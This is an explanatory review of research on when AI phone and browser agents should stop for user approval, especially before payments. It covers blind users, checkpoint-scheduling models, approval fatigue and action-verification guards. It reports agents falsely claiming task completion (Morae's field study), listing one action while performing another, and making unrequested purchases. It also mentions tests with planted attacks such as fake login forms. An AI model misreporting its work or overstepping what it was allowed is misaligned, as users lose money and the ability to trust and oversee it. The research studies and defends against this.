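Purchases are also difficult because some information exists only on the screen. Gu and colleagues used a language model to help determine which MobileWorld tasks an agent could solve with commands alone, and found that 16 of 117 could not be solved this way. A few of these depended on details such as the total in a shopping cart, which no public programming interface provides, so an agent limited to commands could not tell its user what such an order would cost.

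Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *PhoneHarness*. Their agent uses a command or another software tool whenever it can do so reliably, and hands a limited part of the job to a screen-operating agent when that part can only be done in the app. The trace therefore has an outer layer that lists every tool the agent used and what each returned, and an inner layer that holds screenshots and taps for the on-screen steps. In a run that moves between an app and an email tool, the user would have screenshots of the app steps and a text log of the email steps.

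PhoneHarness completed 75.0% of the tasks in its own benchmark, 12.9 percentage points more than the best alternative. The benchmark checks effects as well as answers, such as whether an email went to the right recipient or a calendar event exists. These checks are stronger evidence than the agent's own report. But Li and colleagues wrote them for known tasks, and a person ordering dinner has no such test. Checking the recipient after the agent has sent an email is also too late to stop it, although the benchmark labels some tasks as needing the user's confirmation first.

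PhoneHarness gives commands priority because they fail less often. When an agent can use both methods, there is a good case for preparing an order by whichever is more reliable, then opening the app's own checkout page for the payment. The user can then check the order on a page that the agent did not write.

### When the user cannot see the screen

No arrangement of windows solves the problem for blind users. Many of them use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, explain that this output is sequential, which makes it hard to form an overview of a page or notice that part of it has changed. A sighted person can see the dish, the address and the total at a glance, but someone listening hears them one at a time, among menu labels and offers, and has to remember the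 first while waiting for the last.

Listening also makes verification slow. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind participants described checking AI-generated instructions by carrying out a step, waiting for the screen reader's response and often going back to make sure nothing had broken. Work that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer. One participant said, "sometimes I end up undoing it just to be sure." Trying a step and then undoing it is a sensible way to test a setting, but it doesn't work for irreversible payments.

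A spoken description could save time if it were short, but AI descriptions tend to be long. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. The app's answers were typically more than ten times as long as what the participants had typed or said. Participants wanted the option of shorter answers when they were in a hurry and some means of verification when the stakes were high. These wishes conflict, because the listener cannot check details that the app leaves out to save time.

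Spoken output can also come from either the app or the agent. A screen reader reads aloud the labels and text that the app provides, so it is the closest spoken equivalent of looking at the full screen. A description written by the agent is equivalent to a generated card. The screen reader is therefore more reliable, provided that the app's developers have labelled its buttons and fields properly and the user can reach the page.

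Most agents make that difficult because the user has to follow screenshots or changes on the page. Kodandaram and colleagues built a layer called OLLA that lets blind people give commands, follow progress and review actions through a screen reader. Eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. With GPT-5 as the model, the agent succeeded at 52.5% of them. It partly completed another 431, about a third, getting through 68.3% of the necessary steps on average before stopping. When that happens, a blind user has to work out by ear which steps the agent completed.

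Some participants avoided giving OLLA tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. The success rate therefore covers only the tasks people were willing to give the agent, so it is weak evidence of how OLLA would handle a payment.

### Morae and the choices that nobody mentions

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what blind and low-vision people miss when an agent works for them. Four people used a browser agent for a week and gave it 576 tasks that it could in principle have carried out. The agent reported completing 484 of them but had completed only 189. In 113 cases it had failed, for instance by adding an item to the cart as the cheapest without sorting the list by price. In the other 182 it had made a choice that the user had left open, such as the travel date or which of several equally cheap products to buy.

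In follow-up interviews, Peng and colleagues found that in 95% of the cases where the agent had acted without asking participants what they wanted, the participants had never realised there were several valid options. That percentage comes from only four people, using an agent built on older models. Yet the same four had good reason to want an agent, because on the tasks compared, they worked about five times as fast with it as with a screen reader alone (42 seconds per task against 217).

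In response, Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches a choice that the user's request does not settle. If someone asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, Morae first takes the steps needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price. It then generates questions about the page, such as whether more than one product fits the request. If so, it checks whether it has gathered enough detail for the user to decide. It collects any missing details, such as flavours and ratings, then stops and asks the user. If nothing is ambiguous, it carries on.

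During a pause, Morae generates a small form with labelled headings and controls that a screen reader can operate, and it points out any default values the website has filled in. The user hears a click when the agent selects a button, typing when it enters text, and separate tones for a question and for a completed action. GPT-4o operates the page, but at the end of a task the user can ask for a visual check by a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second model may repeat some of the first one's mistakes, but its check does not assume that the first one's taps worked.

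Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's agent Operator on 256 tasks, half of which contained a choice that called for a pause.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that called for a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that did not | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success overall | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Necessary pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |

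Morae found more of the choices, but it still missed about three in ten, and about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. It also did worse than Operator on tasks with nothing to ask about. Instructing the model to pause when the user's preference was unclear, with three examples, produced only 18.6% of the necessary pauses. Making the agent examine each page for alternatives seems to work much better than a general instruction to ask if unsure.

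Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae is based on, for tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor. They took longer with Morae, 129 seconds on average, against 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI. They also completed more tasks with it (5.5 on average, against 3.9 and 2.6) and made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae to the other two agents.

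Participants rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator. Operator ran on a remote computer and sent back a stream of pictures, which a screen reader on the user's machine cannot read. A sighted user could have checked the stream to see whether a calendar entry had changed, but these participants had to rely on what the agent told them. Participant U5 said of Operator, "I often felt uncertain about whether my requested changes took effect." These self-ratings show that participants felt better informed with Morae, but they don't measure how many wrong results participants would have caught.

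Neither study included a payment. The agent in the field study had instructions not to complete risky steps, such as checking out, on its own, and the shopping tasks in the later study involved finding products and adding them to a cart. Peng and colleagues propose that a future version should score each step for how much it needs a pause, with a lower threshold for payment dialogs than for scrolling. Participants differed on how often they would want the agent to pause. U6 was comfortable letting it carry on alone, but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses because they find it harder to monitor the agent.

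## How often an agent should stop for a check

The people who tried Morae differed on how often it should pause. Pausing after every tap takes too much of the user's time, and pausing only at the end can be too late.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the best intermediate points for users to check an agent's work. They watched people check the work of existing agents, built a mathematical model of the time this takes, and tested the model's schedule with 48 people. The schedule suits tasks in which a mistake only wastes time, so payments need a second calculation that includes the money that could be lost.

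### How people check an agent's work

Eight people each spent 45 minutes with three agents, Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks were booking a hotel in New York, filling an online grocery cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking soup in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task. In the other four, they checked only the result, thinking aloud as they did.

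Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. P4 felt the time had been wasted because the results were so far from the request, and stopping earlier would have allowed P4 to clarify it. P6 disliked checking every step, saying "I'd rather do it myself." One of the agents let users take over its screen at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

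The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. In the hotel task, the request was for a stay from July 4 to July 12. The list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Anyone who checked only the list would have accepted the wrong date.

When a result looked wrong, participants mostly dealt with it in the same four stages:

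1. Confirm: compare the final screenshot with the result they expected.
2. Diagnose: go back to the beginning and inspect the steps in order until the first wrong one.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues call this the CDCR pattern. All 40 runs included the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five runs, participants failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings where what counted as an error was debatable, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was bad but could not find where the problem began.

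### The model of the user's time

The model uses those four stages to schedule checks. It assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that one wrong step spoils everything after it, and that the user searches forward from the last confirmed step to find the error.

Suppose a task has N steps, the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

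T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [diagnose(i, m) + correct(m) + redo(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum Σ runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, since any of them could be the first to go wrong. The other symbols mean:

- **confirm(j)**: the time the user takes to judge whether the state after step j is right
- **P(i, j)**: the chance that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right, found by multiplying the accuracies of those steps
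- **V(j)**: the shortest expected time from step j to the end, if all later checks come at the best points
- **F(i, m)**: the chance that step m is the first wrong one, which is the chance that all the steps between i and m are right times the chance that m is wrong
- **diagnose(i, m)**: the time to inspect the steps one by one from i + 1 to m
- **correct(m)**: the time to tell the agent how to fix step m
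- **redo(m, j)**: the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j
- **V(m − 1)**: the shortest expected time from the last step known to be right, because the repeated steps need checking and may fail again

The user always spends time on the confirmation. If there is no error, the task continues from step j. If there is one, the user also spends time on the search, the correction and the repeat, and the task continues from just before the error.

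The algorithm finds the best schedule by working backward from the end of the task, where there is always a check and V(N) is zero. With one step left, the only option is to check after it. With two steps left, the algorithm compares checking after the next step with checking after both, keeps the option with the lower value, and uses that value when it moves back another step. By the time it reaches the beginning, it has the best next checkpoint for every starting point. A 30-step task requires evaluating only 465 options. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm can run again on the remaining steps.

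Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of this search. Every error must be corrected no matter when the user finds it, so correction time adds the same amount to every schedule.

### A task with two steps

A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand. This example assumes that confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and that the agent gets each step right 80% of the time.

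Start with step 2 alone, after the user has confirmed step 1. The user spends one unit confirming. In 20% of cases the step is wrong, which costs one unit to inspect it, one to redo it, and then the same expected time again:

V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.75

A user who checks after each step goes through this twice, at a total of 3.5 units.

A user who checks only at the end spends one unit on the confirmation. There is a 20% chance that step 1 was wrong, which means inspecting one step, redoing two and starting again. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, which means inspecting two steps, redoing one and then facing the 1.75 units for step 2. Writing E for the total:

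E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), which gives E = 2.95

The single check is therefore cheaper at 80%. At 50% accuracy the order reverses.

| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |

An early check saves more time than it takes when the agent is poor, because it stops the agent from building step 2 on a faulty step 1. When the agent is nearly perfect, the user spends almost all their time on checks, so one check takes about half as long as two.

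### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent that ran at fixed speeds and made errors copied from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. The participants came from a university community, and most used language models at least weekly. Each participant did three kinds of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content, but the error came at the same position.

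| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step used to set the schedule | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks (228.86 seconds) than with one check at the end (264.70 seconds). Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work.

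Intermediate checks helped almost entirely with early errors, which the agent has more time to build on. They cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work. One participant (P39) said of the end-only check, "I don't know which step to check."

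The time saving is probably larger than users would see in practice, even with an agent of the same quality, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracies in the table, between 31% and 34% of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only make those runs longer. Each participant also did one run without an error, but it was not part of a matched pair.

No participant was given a schedule with a check at every step, either. Zhou and colleagues simulated this case instead, along with many other schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times. Average time was high with very few checks, fell as checks were added, and rose again as schedules approached a check at every step. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one in all three tasks. These results support avoiding both extremes, but the simulation uses the same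 assumptions as the model.

### When the final step is a payment

Zhou and colleagues designed their schedule for agents that often fail. They cite success rates of 30% to 60% on several benchmarks, including OSWorld, a set of tasks on desktop computers. By June 2026, a table in R&D World (2026) showed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of that benchmark.

Phone agents have also improved. In the model, any wrong step fails the task, so a task's success rate is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps. The AndroidWorld score that Ying and colleagues measured for Coati then corresponds to about 99% accuracy per step. The MobileWorld scores that *Trace2World* lists for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-UI-Agent correspond to roughly 98.7% and 99.3%. These conversions are rough because tasks vary in length and agents correct some of their mistakes.

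At that level the model places very few checks. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell rapidly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied automated checks that send the agent back to the last good point after a failure. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/p), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step. If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps fail, the agent should run about 20 steps between checks. If only 0.25% of steps fail, it should run about 40. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the paper's forecasts identified the interval that took the least total work for every value of c tried.

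Running the agent in the background would further reduce the number of checks. In the experiment, users spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent. If a user reads something else while waiting, having the agent redo a few steps wastes less of their time. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the redo time in their simulations, the model's checks were further apart.

For a dinner order, however, the task ends after the agent taps "Place order". The model assumes that steps are checked after they run, so as agents improve, it favours a single check at the end, when the user has already paid. It also assumes that a wrong order can be fixed like a badly cropped image, with the user finding the faulty step and the agent repeating everything from there. This accounts for the extra time but not the price of a second dinner.

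The model also counts every step before a user's confirmation as correct, but participants in the first study sometimes missed errors even when they were looking for them.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time. They suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the redo term, and requiring checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. For a purchase, the natural place for a checkpoint is just before payment, once the agent has filled in every detail.

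### What a look is worth

A simple rule can show whether a particular stop is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the step is wrong, d the chance that the user notices if it is, and L the loss that the user could not recover. Looking before the step is worth its cost c when:

q × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. It has three factors because a check prevents a loss only if something is wrong, the user notices it, and there is something to lose.

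Timing people at approval prompts can give a reasonable value for c. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions took 142.1 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. If a person's time is worth $45 an hour, each approval costs about $0.10.

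Suppose a nonrefundable dinner order costs $60, there is a 3% chance that some detail is wrong, and asking the user to check it costs $0.10 of their time. If the user would notice half of such errors, the check is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × $60 = $0.90, nine times its cost. If the user would notice only one in 20, it is worth $0.09, slightly less than its cost. These figures are invented, but the value of a check depends heavily on d, the share of errors the user would notice. A prompt that people approve without reading may not be worth showing even before a $60 payment, and showing it twice would not help much.

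The rule also gives the loss below which a stop is not worthwhile. With the same 3% error rate and $0.10 cost per stop, and a user who notices half the errors, the agent should stop for any loss above $6.67. If the user notices one error in 20, the threshold rises to $66.67.

By contrast, checking isn't worthwhile when the agent adds a dish to the cart. If it adds the wrong one, the user can remove it in perhaps ten seconds, worth about $0.13 at the same hourly rate. Even a user who notices half the errors gains only about a fifth of a cent per check, and each check costs ten cents.

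A wrong dish could still lead to a $60 loss if nobody notices it before the payment, but one look at the checkout can catch it, along with a wrong quantity, address or time. For that check, q is the chance that at least one detail is wrong. If an order has five details and the agent gets each right 99.4% of the time, about 3% of orders contain a mistake. An earlier stop may have a higher d than the stop before payment for choices that the checkout no longer shows, such as a branch that the agent passed over.

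L also changes with the terms of the purchase. It is $30 if the restaurant refunds half, and close to zero while cancellation is free, provided the user discovers the mistake in time. For a message to the wrong person, L has no obvious dollar value, so the user or the designer has to choose one. The rule is therefore better for ranking steps than for calculating exact thresholds. It also doesn't account for false alarms, when a user refuses a correct order.

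*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same calculation to decide how closely to examine each action an agent proposes. It multiplies the chance of failure by the harm that failure would do and by the share of errors a safeguard removes, then compares the result with the safeguard's cost. In the paper's example, a search and an irreversible transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure treats them alike, even though a wrong search can simply be repeated.

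In the CASEL simulation, each run had 20 actions, and each method had the same computing budget for safeguards. When the system gave most scrutiny to the actions it was least sure about, 14.75% of runs included a seriously harmful error, compared with 5.82% when it ranked actions by chance of failure times harm. CASEL's full rule, which also accounts for the burden of interrupting people, had a rate of 7.02% but sent fewer actions to a person (8.7%, against 12.6%). These results support considering potential harm, but the simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors, which makes almost any stop before a payment worthwhile.

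### Why checking every step can make users less safe

If an agent asks for approval at every step, a 14-step order at eight seconds a prompt would take almost two minutes to approve, which is longer than many people need to place the order themselves. Frequent prompts also reduce d for the prompts that matter, which is a greater danger than the lost time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled this effect using 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer who can handle 25 reviews, sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of them through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without any review.

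The exact percentages mean little, because Turan chose the shape of the decline instead of measuring it and deliberately picked many hard cases. But the model shows how an unnecessary prompt can do harm. The prompt takes eight seconds and uses up attention that the user will need at the payment.

Yan's experiment shows less sign of habituation. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding $12 travel insurance. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a language model had already let eight harmless actions through. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions, 53.9%. Some people may have wanted the insurance, so an approval does not prove that they overlooked it. The session also lasted only a few minutes, which may be too short for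 habituation to build up.

A third group in the same study set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but saved little time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. They also approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the rule-setting group. Still, reducing the number of prompts does not seem to make people more careful with the rest.

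As people gain experience with an agent, many stop approving its individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action. That works for code they can restore, but not for a payment, which is hard to reverse.

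According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. That does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may be fine, but it does mean that users get a lot of practice at pressing "approve". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They then stopped checking the agent's actions altogether, and on a phone those actions could include payments.

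*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain", and cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Such actions are likely to be few. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though almost half of those actions were in software engineering. In a dinner order with 14 steps and one payment, about 7% of the steps are irreversible, but an agent that stops only before irreversible steps would still interrupt the order just once.

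### Fewer stops without losing the one before payment

Some products reduce the number of prompts by asking for broader approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a plan once, and others that get permission for a whole session. Both save time, but neither replaces a check before payment, because the user gives approval before the agent has made its mistakes and so has almost no chance of noticing them.

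Another approach is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. This matters for purchases because many stops are meant to find out what the user wants. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the effort of giving it. In tests on tasks including flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat thresholds that the researchers had tuned by hand.

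In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) instead set a fixed limit on how many questions an agent could ask. They ran eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They measured the burden on the user by counting each question as one unit, adding up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary, such as asking for a price that is on the product page. A limit of one to three questions reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions.

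The loss of up to 14% matters because an agent that has used up its questions carries on without the answer. Fewer interruptions justify this for a choice of side dish, but not for a payment. An agent could use its last question to ask how spicy the curry should be, then place the order without showing it to the user. In that study, confirmations that the service's own rules required did not count towards the limit, and the stop before a payment should not count either.

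## How a system recognises the steps that need approval

A system can stop before a payment only if it recognises that the next tap will make one. This can be hard because a button labelled "Continue" may open a new page in one app and place an order in another.

Some systems stop for the user's approval before any step with serious consequences, including every payment. Others stop only when a step conflicts with the user's request, so they stop a payment to the wrong person but let a correct one through. Either kind can miss a step it should have stopped or interrupt the user needlessly.

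### The agent judges for itself

The simplest approach is to let the agent decide. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to sort each screen into one of five types before acting. One type is normal. The other four, which they call untrustworthy, are a fault such as a pop-up or lost connection, a sensitive action such as sharing the phone's location, missing information, and several options that all fit the request. The agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot. It acts if the screen is normal and asks the user a question otherwise. Once the user answers, the agent must act rather than ask again at that step.

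Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, and had people label them. Existing agents identified the type of screen correctly in 47% to 61% of cases, compared with 80% for the best version of VeriOS. The existing agents used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models.

A larger version of VeriOS identified slightly fewer types correctly but responded better overall. It gave the right response on 94% of sensitive screens, 73% of those with missing information and only 48% of those with several valid options. The result for sensitive screens is encouraging, but the published percentages imply that the test contained only 27 of them. The weakest result is for the kind of choice Morae was built to catch, such as which of two equally cheap products to buy. In the 80% figure, mistaking a payment for a normal screen counts the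 same as mistaking a normal screen for a payment.

*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) relies on written instructions instead of training to recognise steps that need approval. Before acting on a screen relevant to the task, the agent follows a prompt to check whether the action would enter private details, such as a name or password, and then whether it involves a login, verification, a payment or submitting an order. If either is true, the agent calls for help, and the system uses a second prompt to classify the problem. If changing the request would solve it, the agent asks the user for the change, such as a new spending limit when a drink costs more than the current one. For private details and payments, it asks the user to operate the screen directly. The user therefore makes the final tap on the app's own page, which is better evidence of what they are approving than a summary.

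ReInAgent completed 74 of 90 shopping, food delivery, flight and hotel tasks when it had notes on how each app works. It detected 32 of the 41 conflicts between a request and what the app offered. Jia and colleagues report ten measures, but none shows how often the agent handed the payment step over to the user as instructed.

Self-judgement tends to fail when the agent misunderstands the screen, because the same model chooses the tap and decides whether to ask for approval. An agent that mistakes "Continue" for a link to the next page has no reason to ask. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ReInAgent may overlook details and conflicts on crowded screens, and checkout pages are often crowded.

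### A second model checks each action

A separate model can check the agent's proposed action before it runs. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built one small enough to run on the phone, so pictures of payments and messages do not have to leave the device. The model receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a running note about the task. It gives separate verdicts on whether the action would itself do something the user has not authorised and whether to allow or block it. When the model blocks an action, its output also includes what the agent should correct or confirm with the user.

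The model needs two verdicts because a mistake may become visible several steps before it does any harm. In one example, the user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel:

1. At step 2, the agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp.
2. At step 6, it selects a recipient with a different number. No money has moved, but MobileGrail may already block the action.
3. At step 8, it taps "Send", which only opens a confirmation dialog.
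4. At step 9, it taps "Confirm", which transfers the money. MobileGrail must block this tap if it has not stopped the agent earlier.

By step 6, the model can no longer see the WhatsApp page, because it sees only three earlier steps. The running note keeps Daniel's number, what the user has authorised and any conflicting instructions that appeared on the screen. Zhang and colleagues tested the note on 35 pairs of steps in which the agent took the same action, once with the user's permission and once without. The model judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs with the full note, but in only seven without the part about authorisation. Turan describes a similar problem with coding agents, where reading a secret, writing it to a public file and publishing that file may each look safe.

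The landlord example shows how a model can catch a mistake that a user might miss. An agent is preparing a $1,500 transfer to the user's landlord, Cedarwood Management. The contact list has two entries with that name, one of which has the same phone number as the user's roommate, Mia. The landlord's email gave an email address for the payment and mentioned neither phone number. When the agent tries to select the other entry, the verdict is that the tap is safe because it moves no money, but that the system should block it because nothing connects the number to the landlord. The agent can then use the email address. A user who saw only the final payment page might see the right name and amount and approve the transfer.

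The $1,500 transfer took place in a simulation, and a larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote the verdict as a training example for MobileGrail. The example therefore shows what Zhang and colleagues want the small model to learn. Other tests are needed to measure how well the small model performs.

For those tests, the researchers built 210 runs in which an agent did something unauthorised, and paired each with a legitimate run of the same operation. The main version of MobileGrail, with two billion parameters, let through 20.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 15.7% of the legitimate runs at least once. The researchers also used it to guard a working agent on 110 tasks with planted attacks, such as fake login forms. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because a blocked agent could correct itself and continue. Partly successful attacks rose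 from 12 to 18 because the benchmark counts an attack that the guard interrupts as partly successful.

Buttons with unclear effects are a common source of error. In the simulated Dropbox app, "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog, but "Share" shares the file immediately. A model that expects a dialog after every button will sometimes intervene too late. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept an early "unsafe" verdict on an unclear button, provided the action was unauthorised.

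MobileGrail checks for conflicts, so it is not designed to show the user every payment. Its instructions allow any payment that the request covers, "however consequential", so a correct dinner order would go through without asking the user for approval. The test violations came from attack scenarios, so they are weaker evidence of how it handles ordinary mistakes, such as using a pre-filled office address. Checking each action took the fastest version a median of 4.7 seconds on a high-end phone chip, which would add more than a minute to a 14-step order.

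### Rules that an app's developer helps to write

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, avoid asking a model about every action. Their system, VeriSafe Agent, uses a language model to turn the request into logical conditions at the start, and ordinary code then checks the agent's actions against them. The dinner order might become:

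Cart(dish = "vegetable curry", quantity = 2) ∧ Delivery(address = "home", date = today, time = 19:00) → PlaceOrder

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that everything on the left must be true before the agent may place the order. The system works in four steps:

1. The app's developer lists the facts that matter, such as the quantity and the address, and adds code that reads them from the app.
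2. The language model writes the conditions using only those facts. Code checks that they are well formed, and further model calls translate them back into English and compare the result with the original request.
3. When the agent taps a button, the developer's code intercepts the tap and works out what it would change, before the button's own code runs.
4. If the tap would place the order and any condition is false, the system blocks it and tells the agent which condition failed.

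The system treats a condition as false until it has observed the fact that the condition depends on. This could catch an empty time field that shows "7:00 pm" as a grey hint, as long as the developer's code reads the field's value and ignores the hint. Smaller mismatches along the way produce only a warning, because an agent that is adding three apples to a cart will first have one in the cart, then two.

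Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 apps. In half of them, the recorded actions matched the instruction. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail so that they did not match. The best version wrongly flagged four of the 150 correct runs (2.7%) and missed one of the 150 wrong ones (0.7%). That version started with a list of suitable conditions for each request. Without the list, overall accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.3%. On 25 difficult tasks, the phone agent completed 10 alone and 23 with feedback from the best version.

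These error rates are far lower than MobileGrail's, but the test conditions were favourable. Lee and colleagues did not have the commercial apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand in place of the developers. In practice, each developer would have to add the code and keep it up to date. Lee and colleagues estimate that it would take about ten lines per app. The method offers no protection in a delivery app whose developer has not added it.

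The developer's choices also determine which mistakes the system can find. If the listed facts leave out the delivery address, no condition can check it. Too much detail causes false alarms, so Lee and colleagues advise developers to start with detailed facts and then remove any that cause problems. The system compares text by similarity of meaning, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This could also lead it to accept the wrong branch of a restaurant if the names are close enough.

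A more serious weakness is that VeriSafe Agent runs its full check only when the agent marks its own action as critical. If the agent fails to mark "Place order", the system gives a warning but lets the tap through if the agent repeats it. The strict check of the order against the request therefore depends on the agent recognising the payment step. A developer could remove that dependence by marking the order button as critical in the app's own code.

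### Rules that the user writes

Users can also set their own rules, such as "ask me before spending money". Yan tested this in the simulated day of email, travel and errands, and registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The assistant attempted 18 actions: 11 that the day's tasks required, such as booking a $35 airport ride, and seven that overreached, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

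Thirty-four participants decided on every action, and 44 decided only on those a language model referred to them. The other 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, were in none of these categories and ran automatically.

Yan assigned the categories by hand, so the system never mistook a purchase for something else. The experiment therefore shows what users' rules achieve when recognition is perfect. The 35 rule-setters faced 245 overreaching actions between them:

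| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and refused 66 |
| Allow | 15 | All ran |
| Never | 31 | The system blocked all of them |

Together, the rules and the participants' refusals stopped 97 of the 245 actions (about 40%). The group that decided on every action stopped 59.6%, and the group that relied on the model's referrals stopped 53.9%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-setters' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group that relied on the model's referrals, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

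Recruiting extra people only for the rule-setting group does not seem to explain the result, because among participants who joined before that change, the gap between this group and the group that decided on every action was 25 points. Yan had also predicted that rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences better than the model's referrals, but neither prediction held. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

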